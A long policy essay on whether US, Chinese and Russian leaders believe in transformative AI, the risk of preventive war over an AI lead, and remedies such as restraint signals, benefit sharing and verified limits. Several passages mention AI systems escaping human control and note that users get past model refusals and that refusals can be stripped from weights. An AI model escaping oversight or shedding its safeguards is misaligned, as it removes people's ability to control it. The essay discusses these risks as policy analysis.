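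Such a test would need many more runs than anyone has reported. If a belief in short timelines doubled the share of groups that chose to attack, from 20 to 40 per cent, researchers would need about 80 runs of each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. That makes 160 runs, about three times as many as Girven counts for all nine scenarios. Even 160 would be too few if attacks were much rarer, as they presumably would be among players who took nuclear retaliation seriously.

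## Do governments hold these beliefs?

The players in RAND's exercises learned from a briefing that China had begun a crash programme to build AGI. Real governments must form their own view of AI, and they seldom publish it in full. Leaders also use speeches and strategy papers to attract investors, please voters and influence rivals, so a government's actions are usually better evidence of its beliefs than its leaders' statements.

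### What would count as evidence

If a government expected transformative AI within about three years and thought the first country to have it might gain a lasting advantage, its official strategy would discuss that possibility and plan for the next few years. It would spend heavily on the most advanced systems and on protecting them from spies. Its intelligence agencies would monitor foreign AI laboratories much as they monitor foreign nuclear programmes, and its armed forces would hurry to protect their nuclear weapons from whatever AI might be able to do by 2029. It would also make choices that would look foolish if the technology were decades away, such as giving up a profitable export market or putting private laboratories under military guard.

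Most conduct fits more than one belief, which limits what an outsider can infer from it. As a hypothetical example, suppose an outsider sees a 20 per cent chance that a government holds this strong belief. Suppose also that governments with the belief would start a dialogue on AI 80 per cent of the time, and those without it 60 per cent of the time. News of a dialogue should then raise the outsider's estimate only to 25 per cent. A crash programme to build AGI would be much stronger evidence. If half of the governments with the belief would start one, but only 2 per cent of the others would, news of a programme should raise the estimate from 20 to 86 per cent. Finding no programme should lower it to about 11 per cent.

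### The United States

The strongest statement of the belief from an official American body came in 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, as Rendall and colleagues recount. But the commission only advises Congress and can't fund or order such a programme itself. The original Manhattan Project took about 0.4 per cent of American output in its peak year, which would be roughly $120 billion today. No public federal programme to build AGI is close to that size.

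This is weaker evidence than it seems, because American companies already spend more than that on data centres. A president who expected AGI in 2028 might be happy to leave the work to them, but he would probably still want to decide who could use the results and stop China from stealing them. Rendall and colleagues see nothing yet like the secrecy and controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race.

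The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, in July 2025. The plan compares AI's potential to an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance all at once. It recommends that intelligence agencies collect information on foreign frontier AI projects and compare how quickly rivals' security services and armed forces adopt AI. A government that took transformative AI seriously would want this information. Most of the plan, however, is about exports, worker training, fewer regulations and faster permits for data centres, which a government would want for any industry it expected to be large and profitable.

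Some of the administration's early decisions are hard to reconcile with a strong belief in transformative AI. In early 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting body, targeted all federal employees still on probation for dismissal. According to Rendall and colleagues, this group included most of the government's AI staff. A government that expected AI to decide the balance of power within a few years would surely have protected these people, who were among the few officials able to judge whether a laboratory's claims were true. The cuts were indiscriminate, though, so they may only show that nobody senior was thinking about AI at the time.

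On 19 November 2026, President Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "the greatest technological transformation since the Industrial Revolution", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Taken literally, this is close to the definition of transformative AI. But he said AI was already bringing prosperity, and he gave no date for anything more dramatic. His slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Rendall and colleagues quote, suggests that he also thinks a lead matters a great deal, but it doesn't specify what the winner would get or whether the loser could catch up a year later.

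Trump has also refused to slow AI down. In Shenzhen he called it "almost completely good", admitted it had some bad elements, and said the United States would not allow "globalist regulation" or anything else that might stifle it. In September he had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). His position fits both the belief that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the others and the belief that AI is an ordinary but very valuable industry. It doesn't fit a serious fear that people will lose control of AI, because someone with that fear would want at least the option of stopping.

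The administration's vocabulary is even weaker evidence of what it believes. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for all AI. His officials now do the same, and often shorten it to "SI". So the names of the Super Intelligence Force and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, both from 2026, are no sign that anyone in government expects AI far beyond human ability. A foreign reader who didn't know about the change in terminology could easily think that Washington had suddenly come to expect such AI.

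Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side in AI talks with China, has explained the official view more fully. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he argues that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, which is a worry about present technology. He also thinks China is probably "many years behind" in building its own chips and the systems around them. If the president shares this optimism about the race, he will be less tempted to launch a preventive attack, at least while the American lead lasts.

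### China

China's official plans put more weight on using AI widely than on being the first to build a particular kind. The *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*, published in 2017 by the State Council, China's cabinet, aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In April 2025, Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the party's top leadership, that AI development should be oriented towards applications. The State Council's "AI Plus" policy, published that August, aims for the new generation of smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. It also looks ahead to an "intelligent" economy and society in 2035.

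A government that expected explosive growth in 2028 would have little reason to set a target for 2035. The AI Plus targets fit what Amadori and colleagues call the replacement doctrine, in which AI takes over much human work without overturning the international order. But governments write long-term plans for the most likely future, and they may have unpublished plans for less likely ones.

Translation can also make Chinese leaders seem more or less convinced than they are. In April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. Some translators render this as "artificial general intelligence" and others as "general-purpose AI", which could mean nothing more than a capable chatbot. The Politburo may therefore have been interested in AGI within months of ChatGPT's release, or only in useful products like ChatGPT. Chinese leaders' later emphasis on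 applications makes the second reading a little more likely.

Xi's speeches in 2026 were mainly about access to AI. In July he told a conference in Shanghai that AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country", and warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices". According to The Daily Jagran, he later proposed an open-source AI community with a shared cloud platform for the BRICS group of large emerging economies. If Xi thought that the best model would soon decide the balance of power, he would probably not encourage Chinese companies to give their models away.

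Another explanation for this generosity is that China is behind. It loses little by publishing models that the leader has already surpassed. Publishing them also makes it harder for the leader's companies to charge high prices, and gains China friends who build on its technology. If Xi expected China to take the lead, he might think differently about open models. A decision to stop Chinese companies from publishing their best models would therefore be a useful sign that his beliefs, or China's position, had changed.

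Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as though it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. The scepticism about language models among influential people in China, mentioned earlier, may be part of the reason. Beijing's reluctance to admit the H200 chips it was allowed to buy also suggests that it is not racing. Chinese leaders may still think AI is important. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says that the Chinese armed forces want to use AI to make decisions faster than their enemies, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Wanting this does not require an opinion about superintelligence.

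China may also be deliberately staying close behind so that it can copy American results and make better use of them, a possibility that Mueller raised. This fast-follower strategy makes sense if Chinese leaders expect AI to spread slowly through economies and armed forces, and expect to be able to copy or steal American methods. It makes much less sense if they expect the leader to pull away within weeks. Nobody outside the leadership can be sure that this is a strategy, because China would look much the same if it were racing as fast as it could but was held back by a shortage of chips.

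### Russia

In 2017 Vladimir Putin told schoolchildren that whoever became the leader in AI would "become the ruler of the world". This is Russia's best-known statement on the subject and one of the strongest by any head of state. Putin added that a monopoly would be undesirable, and promised that Russia would share its knowledge if it took the lead. Russia adopted a national AI strategy in 2019, with goals up to 2030, but its companies have not become serious competitors to those of the United States and China.

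Since 2022 the war in Ukraine has taken money, attention and many of the skilled people that a large AI programme would need. Even if Putin believes what he said in 2017, he could still be unable to join the race. His beliefs matter mostly because Russia has nuclear weapons. But if Russia developed a new weapon, it would be hard to tell whether fear of AI was a reason, as it is with Poseidon.

### What the two governments have agreed

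Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, and their governments then announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* reproduces both announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House refers to a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the State Council to an "AI Dialogue". The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the State Council still used "AI" the next day.

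Economic officials run the dialogue on both sides. According to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the first round in September, and officials prepared the second, set for 27 November, through the channel the two countries use for trade talks. Governments that mainly saw AI as a threat to their nuclear deterrents would probably have involved defence officials from the start. But the two governments may have used the trade channel simply because it was working.

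In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times. He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two sides. On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted China's access to advanced chips in foreign data centres, and on 19 November Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes a friendly, hour-long meeting that left disputes over chips unresolved. The two leaders expected to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

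The most striking result of Shenzhen was an understanding about military AI. Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, but neither government put this in a written statement after the talks, according to VOA. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported that Xi wanted the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control" (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). This wording is broader than Bessent's and commits China to less.

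It is also unclear what the understanding requires. Volny's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report, asks whether a commander would have to confirm every strike or could approve a whole operation once, perhaps pressing a button on Monday and leaving the AI to choose targets until Friday. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Xi and President Biden set a narrower precedent in November 2024, when they agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

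Governments have reason to make these agreements even if they don't expect transformative AI. An incident channel is useful if a present-day system gets loose in another country's networks, and a rule about human involvement makes sense for drones that already exist. Governments that expected one of them to gain a decisive advantage soon would also need to discuss what each was building and how fast. The understanding limits how armed forces use AI but does not limit its development. Bessent said explicitly that it had nothing to do with the competition for supremacy.

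The conduct described so far fits the strong belief unevenly:

| Conduct | Fit with a strong belief | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's refusal to slow development | Fits a belief in a decisive lead, but not a fear of losing control | Protecting a profitable industry |
| November limits on chips in foreign data centres | Good | Ordinary rivalry, and the spying scandal at Nvidia |
| Licensed sales of H200s to China | Poor | A judgement that older chips matter less |
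| Cuts to federal AI staff in 2025 | Poor | Officials made the cuts without considering AI |
| Chinese targets for adoption up to 2035 | Poor | Public plans cover only the most likely future |
| Chinese support for open models | Poor | A follower can weaken the leader this way |
| AI dialogue and incident channel | Weak but positive | Worry about accidents with present systems |

Most of the American evidence against a strong belief is older than the evidence for it. The staff cuts came in early 2025 and the decision to sell H200s in December 2025, while the dialogue and the new chip limits came in the autumn of 2026. Officials in Washington may be becoming more convinced, but these few events have several other explanations, and the president's own statements don't show a clear change. China's conduct more consistently suggests that its government sees AI as an important technology that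 will take years to spread.

### Laboratories, advisers and leaders

People who run AI companies express much stronger beliefs than heads of government do. Amadori and colleagues quote Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who thought the equivalent of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. They also cite investor material in which Anthropic claimed that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up later. Such claims help raise money, which is a reason to discount them, but many of the people who make them seem sincere.

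Chinese companies and scientists differ from their government too. The chief executive of Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, has called AGI the company's primary objective. At an international meeting in Beijing in 2024, AI scientists issued a statement that humanity had to coordinate to avert a possible catastrophe, and proposed red lines for AI development. Neither such strong ambition nor such strong fear has yet become the main theme of Chinese leaders' public statements.

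Advisers and companies also have an interest in what leaders believe. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who finds that the idea of China racing to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry. In August 2026, for instance, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote of the importance of actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Rendall and colleagues compare the lobbying to earlier cases in which groups with special access to information, and something to gain from competition, exaggerated a foreign threat.

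But leaders don't simply repeat what the industry tells them. President Trump has so far accepted its warnings about China and mostly set aside its warnings about AI itself. In September 2026 prominent people in technology and politics called for stricter regulation of AI, and Trump rejected the idea. In November Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in an essay called "Superintelligence is Arriving" that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a system a thousand times more capable than they are. According to VOA, Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari responded by calling for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

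Foreign governments may struggle to tell these voices apart, as Global Times's reaction to the CNAS report suggests. A Chinese analyst who also read the commission's proposal could reasonably conclude that Washington was planning to use a decisive lead, and an American analyst could make the same mistake about Beijing based on Alibaba's statements.

### If leaders dismiss superintelligence

Rendall and colleagues argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a race to superintelligence carries three dangers: the United States might lose, the race might lead to war, and people might lose control of the resulting system. Leaders who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are less likely to start a preventive war, as noted earlier, but they also have no reason to prepare for a system that escapes control.

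Even careful scholars can have this reaction. James Fearon, whose work on nuclear deterrence appears above, has asked how anyone can usefully define something that by hypothesis we can't yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a danger can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Nobody could have imagined viruses before modern medicine, yet biological warfare is now a real risk. The reply is fair, but it shows only that the danger could be real, not how much a government should spend on it or which of many unfamiliar dangers to worry about.

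Governments and companies might also become complacent later, if the first AGI seemed to do what people wanted. The paper compares this to nuclear weapons, where decades without nuclear war have led states to behave as though deterrence will always work. Even a 1 per cent annual risk of nuclear war would add up to a 63 per cent chance over a century.

It might seem that someone should simply convince leaders that superintelligence is possible. Whether that would help depends on what exactly they come to believe. Suppose that if leaders ignore the subject, there is a 1 per cent chance of a preventive war over AI and a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If they came to believe in both its power and its danger, the chance of war might rise to 3 per cent while the chance of losing control fell to 6. If they believed only in its power, the chance of war might still be 3 per cent and the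 chance of losing control might rise to 15, because they would race. (The figures are invented.)

Trump's public statements are closer to the second kind of belief than to the first, although he may hold neither very firmly. Rendall and colleagues worry about this combination. A race gives companies a reason to cut corners, as Brundage warned, and makes it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research. Talk of a race can also be self-fulfilling. China doesn't appear to be racing now, but it might feel compelled to start if American leaders kept insisting that a race was under way.

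Some advocates of racing answer, like supporters of chip controls, that a lead improves safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States could also use its lead to set the terms of an international safety regime. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes China would not start a preventive war first, and that the American government would want to use its lead to improve safety. They see little sign of such a desire in an administration that promises "global AI dominance".

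Leaders who dismiss superintelligence have less reason to go to war over it, but that might change if they saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. They might then have only a few weeks to decide what to do, without the preparations they might have made if they had taken superintelligence seriously for years, such as protecting their nuclear forces and agreeing with rivals on a way to check each other's projects.

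## What could lower the temptation to use force?

Governments could start preparing now for a rival's breakthrough. Most proposals would change one term in the earlier rough formula, in which an attack looks worthwhile when q × h × e × L > c. Here q is the chance that a rival gains a large lead in AI, h the chance that it would exploit the lead, e the chance that an attack would prevent this, L the loss if nothing prevented it, and c the cost of attacking.

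| Remedy | What it changes | Who has to trust whom |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting AI projects | Lowers e | Nobody, though a would-be attacker has to believe that the defences work |
| Threatening retaliation | Raises c | The attacker has to believe that the victim would identify it and respond |
| Countering a rival's AI weapons | Lowers L | Nobody, though a government has to trust its own countermeasures |
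| Promising restraint | Lowers h | The weaker state has to trust the leader, including its future governments |
| Sharing AI's benefits | Raises c | The weaker state has to trust the leader to keep sharing, and the leader has to trust it not to misuse the technology |
| Verified limits on development | Lowers q | Each side has to trust the inspections |

### Protection and retaliation

In his chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller sorts the ways to prevent an attack on an AI project into three strategies: protect and pre-empt, threaten and respond, and reassure and reward.

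Most protection costs a state money and slows its research before anyone attacks. The more the state values reaching AGI first, the more it will resent the delay. An attacker can also choose among data centres, chip factories, software and staff, so protecting some of them may achieve little if the others remain exposed.

Even passive protection can alarm a rival. A country would bury its data centres and spread them out if it feared sabotage, but also if it meant to race to superintelligence whatever anyone else did. Mueller points out that most of these measures add little offensive military power, so they should worry a rival less than new missiles would. That is less reassuring if the rival fears the AI inside the data centres. His first strategy also includes destroying the rival's means of attack before it can use them. This would do little to lower the temptation to use force, since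 the rival would probably conclude that a war was coming.

Threatening retaliation would add relatively little to American spending, because the United States already maintains forces meant to deter China. But a threat to destroy the attacker's AI projects may not be enough, because a country about to lose the AI race might willingly sacrifice its own projects to cripple the leader's. The United States would therefore have to threaten targets beyond AI, which makes a larger war more likely.

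A government can make its threats more believable by committing itself publicly, or by putting data centres near towns so that a strike on them would be more likely to escalate. Delaney suggests the opposite, remote sites, for people who favour MAIM. A government can also announce exactly what would trigger retaliation, but then a rival can safely do anything just short of that. Mueller is more enthusiastic about improving the tracing of covert attacks. Better tracing makes retaliation more credible without threatening anyone who doesn't attack, and should make a government less likely to punish the wrong country.

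### Riding out the transition

The AGI Rideout strategy proposed by Frelinger and Mueller combines protecting AI projects with countering the weapons that a rival's AI might produce. It aims to avoid disaster whoever reaches AGI first and to leave American leaders with as many options as possible afterwards, not to win the race or slow it down. A government that expects to survive a rival's lead has less reason to attack to prevent it. The United States could also follow this strategy without trusting China's assurances.

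Countermeasures can look aggressive. A system that could disable China's AI-enabled weapons would protect the United States from attack, but it would also be useful in a war that the United States started. The safest countermeasures are probably those that preserve a country's own ability to retaliate, such as better-protected communications, because they don't reduce a rival's ability to retaliate.

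A similar proposal comes from another RAND researcher, Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. His "Resilient Equilibrium" has four parts:

- The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects.
- The United States would gather much better intelligence on AI programmes in China and elsewhere.
- It would keep investing in AI so that it didn't fall far behind.
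- It would make the whole of society more resilient, for example through stronger cybersecurity and practice at operating when important systems fail.

Mazarr offers this as an alternative to MAIM. He argues that neither country could hit hundreds of the other's AI sites without using nuclear weapons. He also thinks MAIM misreads the Cold War, in which peace depended on each side's ability to retaliate rather than on a standing threat to strike first.

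His proposal depends on AI progressing gradually. He expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps and to reach some fields long before others. Discoveries would still need testing and products would still need manufacturing, so no country would become dominant all at once. He is more worried about separate incidents, such as a terrorist's engineered virus or an AI system that escapes control. Bombing another country's data centres would do little to prevent most of them, but a resilient society could recover from them.

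If Mazarr is right about the pace, there is little temptation to attack. The promise not to attack would probably fail if he is wrong, because a government that expected to be at a rival's mercy soon would have little to lose by breaking it. He accepts that leaders who mistakenly expected a sudden jump might behave dangerously, but thinks the evidence of gradual progress will be clear enough to calm them. This seems optimistic, since forecasters looking at much the same evidence disagree by decades. Investing to avoid falling behind could also look like racing, particularly if both governments want a margin of safety.

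### Can a country promise not to dominate?

*Demonstrating Restraint*, by Liam Patell of the research organisation GovAI and Oliver Guest of IAPS, examines how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if AI gave it the power to do so. Patell and Guest see this as serving American interests. A preventive war would badly harm the United States even if it won, and during the Cold War the country sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep the balance stable rather than to win.

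A promise by itself costs nothing, so an aggressive government would make it too. A costly signal is meant to be harder to fake. Patell and Guest consider four kinds:

- **Tying hands** means making it expensive to break a promise later. A president might make the promise in public, so that voters and allies would object if the government broke it.
- **Sunk costs** are costs that a country pays immediately and can't recover, such as the cost of mobilising troops.
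- **Instalment costs** fall due later whatever the country does, like the upkeep of a foreign military base.
- **Reducible costs** are costs that a country pays immediately but can partly recover by keeping its promise, as with a deposit.

A hypothetical example shows why sunk and instalment costs don't help here. Suppose a preventive war would do 20 units of harm to the United States, and dominating its rivals would be worth 100 units to an aggressive American government and nothing to a restrained one. The restrained government would accept costs of up to 20 units to avoid the war. The aggressive one would accept up to 120, because peace would also give it the chance to dominate. It would therefore match any costs the restrained government was willing to accept, and China would learn nothing about which kind of government it faced.

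Tying hands and reducible costs can work because the penalty depends on what the government does. With a penalty of 30 for breaking the promise, domination would still be worth 70 to the aggressive government, so it would break its word. Even the aggressive government would keep its promise if the penalty were more than 100, and China would then be safe without knowing which kind of government it faced.

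A penalty large enough to make a country keep its promises would be hard to find, because a decisive strategic advantage would weaken the usual penalties. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. American voters also might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, especially if the United States seemed to benefit.

They call the other main obstacle the type shift problem. An American government might sincerely intend to show restraint but change its mind once domination became easy, or lose an election to people who had never agreed to restraint. In their simplest model of this, the rival keeps the peace only if the chance of such a change is no greater than the harm it would suffer from war divided by the harm it would suffer from being dominated. If domination would be five times as bad for China as war, the limit is 20 per cent. With three presidential elections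 before the United States gained its advantage, each with a 10 per cent chance of bringing in a government that would abuse it, the total chance would be about 27 per cent. That is above the limit, so in this model China would attack even if it fully trusted the current president.

Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could appoint officials with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty, or give Congress more control over decisions to use force. They also suggest that AI companies could add respect for sovereignty to their model specifications, the documents that set out how a developer wants its AI to behave. They think any one of these steps would probably be too weak, but several together might be enough.

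A law requiring consultation with Congress might not cover an AI-enabled first strike, depending on its wording. One bill introduced in 2014 would have required consultation about combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or were expected to last, more than a week. An AI-enabled first strike might involve no soldiers and be over in a day. Attempts to reassure rivals could also backfire. If the Pentagon promised Congress more information about secret weapons derived from AI, China might conclude that such weapons were on the way.

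### Giving up the option

A more drastic approach is what Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. The United States would act now to make dominating its rivals later very hard or impossible, so that they wouldn't need to trust its intentions. For example, it might build only AI systems that lacked the abilities needed for domination, or that refused to use them whoever gave the order.

Nobody knows how to make an AI reliably refuse to help with an attack. Users often get AI models to do things their developers tried to prevent, and anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply remove its tendency to refuse. Even an AI that did refuse might still contribute to scientific discoveries that made a new weapon possible, or help build a successor without the same limits. Developers could try to make each generation of AI pass its limits on to the next, but this might prevent them from correcting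 mistakes, and somebody could use the same method to make bad principles permanent.

Weapons could also be built with limits on when or where they work. An "active shield" is a weapon that can fire only after its owner has been attacked. It would have to detect an attack, and its owner would have a reason to learn how to fake one. In negotiations, each side would push for a test of whether an attack had happened that it secretly knew how to cheat. A simpler limit would be easier to agree on. For example, a missile that disabled itself on entering a rival's airspace would only have to detect its own location. The rival would still have to be confident that there were no other missiles without the limit.

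The United States could also give its rivals something to hold hostage. Patell and Guest suggest keeping many American AI chips in a country that Washington has little control over. American companies would use the chips remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. But the chips could quickly lose their value as a hostage. Suppose 30 of America's 100 units of computing power were abroad, and the 70 at home doubled every year. After two years, the chips abroad would provide 30 units out of 310, or about a tenth. The United States would have to continue sending chips abroad to keep the arrangement working.

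An even more speculative idea is a system that would automatically cut the power to important military data centres if it detected an American first strike. But an enemy could cripple American forces by faking evidence of such a strike. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to give up this much control at present, and aren't sure that it should.

### Why partial doubt helps

All this assumes that China is certain the United States will gain a decisive strategic advantage. China may instead doubt that such an advantage is possible, or that the United States would be the country to get it. Patell and Guest think this second case is more realistic, and it makes reassurance much easier.

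In the example above, China attacks if it sees more than a 20 per cent chance of being dominated. Suppose it thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, and a 50 per cent chance that the United States would be the one to gain it. That makes the chance of an American advantage 25 per cent. If China also sees a 27 per cent chance that an American government would abuse that advantage, its estimated chance of being dominated is less than 7 per cent, so it does not attack. It would attack only if it thought the chance of abuse was above 80 per cent.

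The promise also needs to last only until China catches up. If China expects to do that within five years, it only has to trust the United States to show restraint until then.

This kind of safety could disappear quickly. If an American company demonstrated something close to superintelligence, both of China's 50 per cent estimates might rise to 90 per cent within weeks. With a 27 per cent chance of abuse, the chance of China being dominated would then be about 22 per cent, just over the limit. The United States should therefore start reassuring its rivals while they still have doubts, and make those reassurances strong enough to survive a surprise. The scepticism IAPS reports in China suggests there may still be time.

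### Sharing the benefits

Mueller's reassure-and-reward strategy includes making peace more attractive. For example, American and Chinese companies might develop some AI systems together or exchange technology. Even a group of American allies that excluded China could reassure Chinese leaders a little, if they expected the allies to restrain the United States. Patell and Guest add that American diplomats could emphasise uses of AI that would help everyone, such as eradicating diseases.

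Mueller thinks rewards work best when they continue over time and depend on good behaviour. In the formula, suppose q, h and e are each one half and L is 40. An attack would then prevent an expected loss of 5, so the government attacks if doing so would cause losses of only 4. If the government also receives benefits worth 2 that would stop after an attack, attacking would cause losses of 6, so it keeps the peace. But if the United States had handed over all the benefits in advance, the government would keep them either way and would still attack.

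If the benefits are conditional, a country that depends on American AI has to worry about losing it, just as the trading state in Copeland's theory worries about losing trade. The United States would worry that China might use shared technology to build weapons or to attack American projects more easily. Sharing medicines would be safer than sharing model weights, but it would do less to reassure a government that feared for its survival.

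### Verified limits

An agreement to limit AI development could remove the threat of a decisive lead without requiring anyone to trust a dominant power. Limiting only one side wouldn't remove that threat. In an interview in RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025), Jim Mitre, a vice-president at RAND, warns that a pause might let China or another country get ahead and perhaps turn the technology into a weapon.

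Each side would therefore have to check that the AI systems it knew about obeyed the limits and that there were no systems it didn't know about. Suppose a government was 90 per cent sure of the first and 70 per cent sure of the second. If the two are independent, it would be only 63 per cent sure that its rival was complying. That is just short of the two-thirds it needed for holding back to make sense in the earlier example of a trust dilemma. Better tests of known systems would help a little, but finding hidden data centres would help much more. Patell and Guest expect that to require fairly intrusive measures, such as tracking large amounts of computing power across the United States.

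Inspections can also create new dangers. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in their chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, say AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control. Its military and civilian uses are so hard to tell apart that inspectors would have to look very closely, and they might then learn industrial secrets or military weaknesses. An inspector who knew where each data centre was and how it was powered would also know how to sabotage it. But if a country hid its data centres to protect them from attack, others couldn't verify that it wasn't cheating.

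One way around this might be to build the checks into the chips, which would then enforce agreed limits without revealing everything the chips were doing. According to Patell and Guest, this technology might take several years to develop, which is too long if the earliest forecasts of transformative AI are right.

Vaynman and Volpe propose a less ambitious "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. Its members would make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, for example by using separate hardware or watermarks that others could check. Companies might join because governments would pay more for approved products or shut nonmembers out of valuable markets. The cartel could make AI weapons easier to limit, but it would do much less to discourage a preventive attack, because the system a rival fears most might belong to a private company and have no military purpose yet. Vaynman and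 Volpe don't expect either country to gain a long enough lead to reshape the world, so this problem matters less to them than to someone who expects a decisive advantage.

The United States and China could also begin by cooperating against dangers to both, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons or autonomous AI agents setting off a crisis. RAND's *Potential for U.S.-China Cooperation on Reducing AI Risks* (2025) treats the 2024 agreement on human control of nuclear weapons as a modest foundation for such cooperation, and officials could continue the work in the dialogue that began in 2026. James Fearon compares the misuse of AI in chemistry and biology to nuclear proliferation, which Washington and Moscow came to see as a shared problem. He adds that prohibited work would be far harder to monitor in biology, because so much of the research is legitimate and valuable. Success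 would give the two countries some practice at checking each other's claims, though it would not settle who leads in AI.

### What should leaders hear?

None of these remedies will achieve much unless leaders take advanced AI seriously. The AI Futures Project wrote in *Early US policy priorities for AGI* that as of 2025 only a handful of people in the US government understood what was going on in AI. It wanted officials to learn how companies train AI and how a rapid take-off might unfold, so that decisions about the future wouldn't be left to the heads of the laboratories.

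But the same warning can lead to different policies. In a *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump's Transition Team*, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, presented AGI as a competition the United States had to win and called for "moonshot" programmes modelled on the Manhattan Project. Mitre thinks such a programme makes sense if the only aim is to stay ahead, but that it might spur China to race and so make the world less stable. Beall (2025), in *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, calls AGI a greater challenge than nuclear weapons and thinks there may be only three years to act. He wants the armed forces to adopt AI faster and also wants diplomacy with China. An official who accepted all of this could easily fund military AI and neglect the diplomacy.

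Mueller advises a country that leads the race not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its military power if its rival already feels insecure. The US government hasn't followed this advice. According to *AI and Grand Strategy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, the Trump administration declares in its National Security Strategy that AI "will decide the future of military power". Even a more careful government would struggle to calm its rivals, because AI companies are louder and need to attract investors, which gives them a reason to exaggerate.

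Keeping leaders ignorant would only delay the problem. Mitre wants to bring together technologists who understand AI but know little about national security, and security officials who know little about AI. A good briefing would cover every term in the formula, not just the danger of a rival's lead, and would explain how the United States could protect itself without attacking.

Such a briefing could still make an attack more likely if the evidence suggested that a rival's lead would be decisive and that sabotage would work, and an honest adviser would have to include that evidence. The adviser can speak in private, but many safeguards need money and laws. To get them, officials have to persuade Congress that AI could transform the balance of power, and Beijing will hear that argument too.
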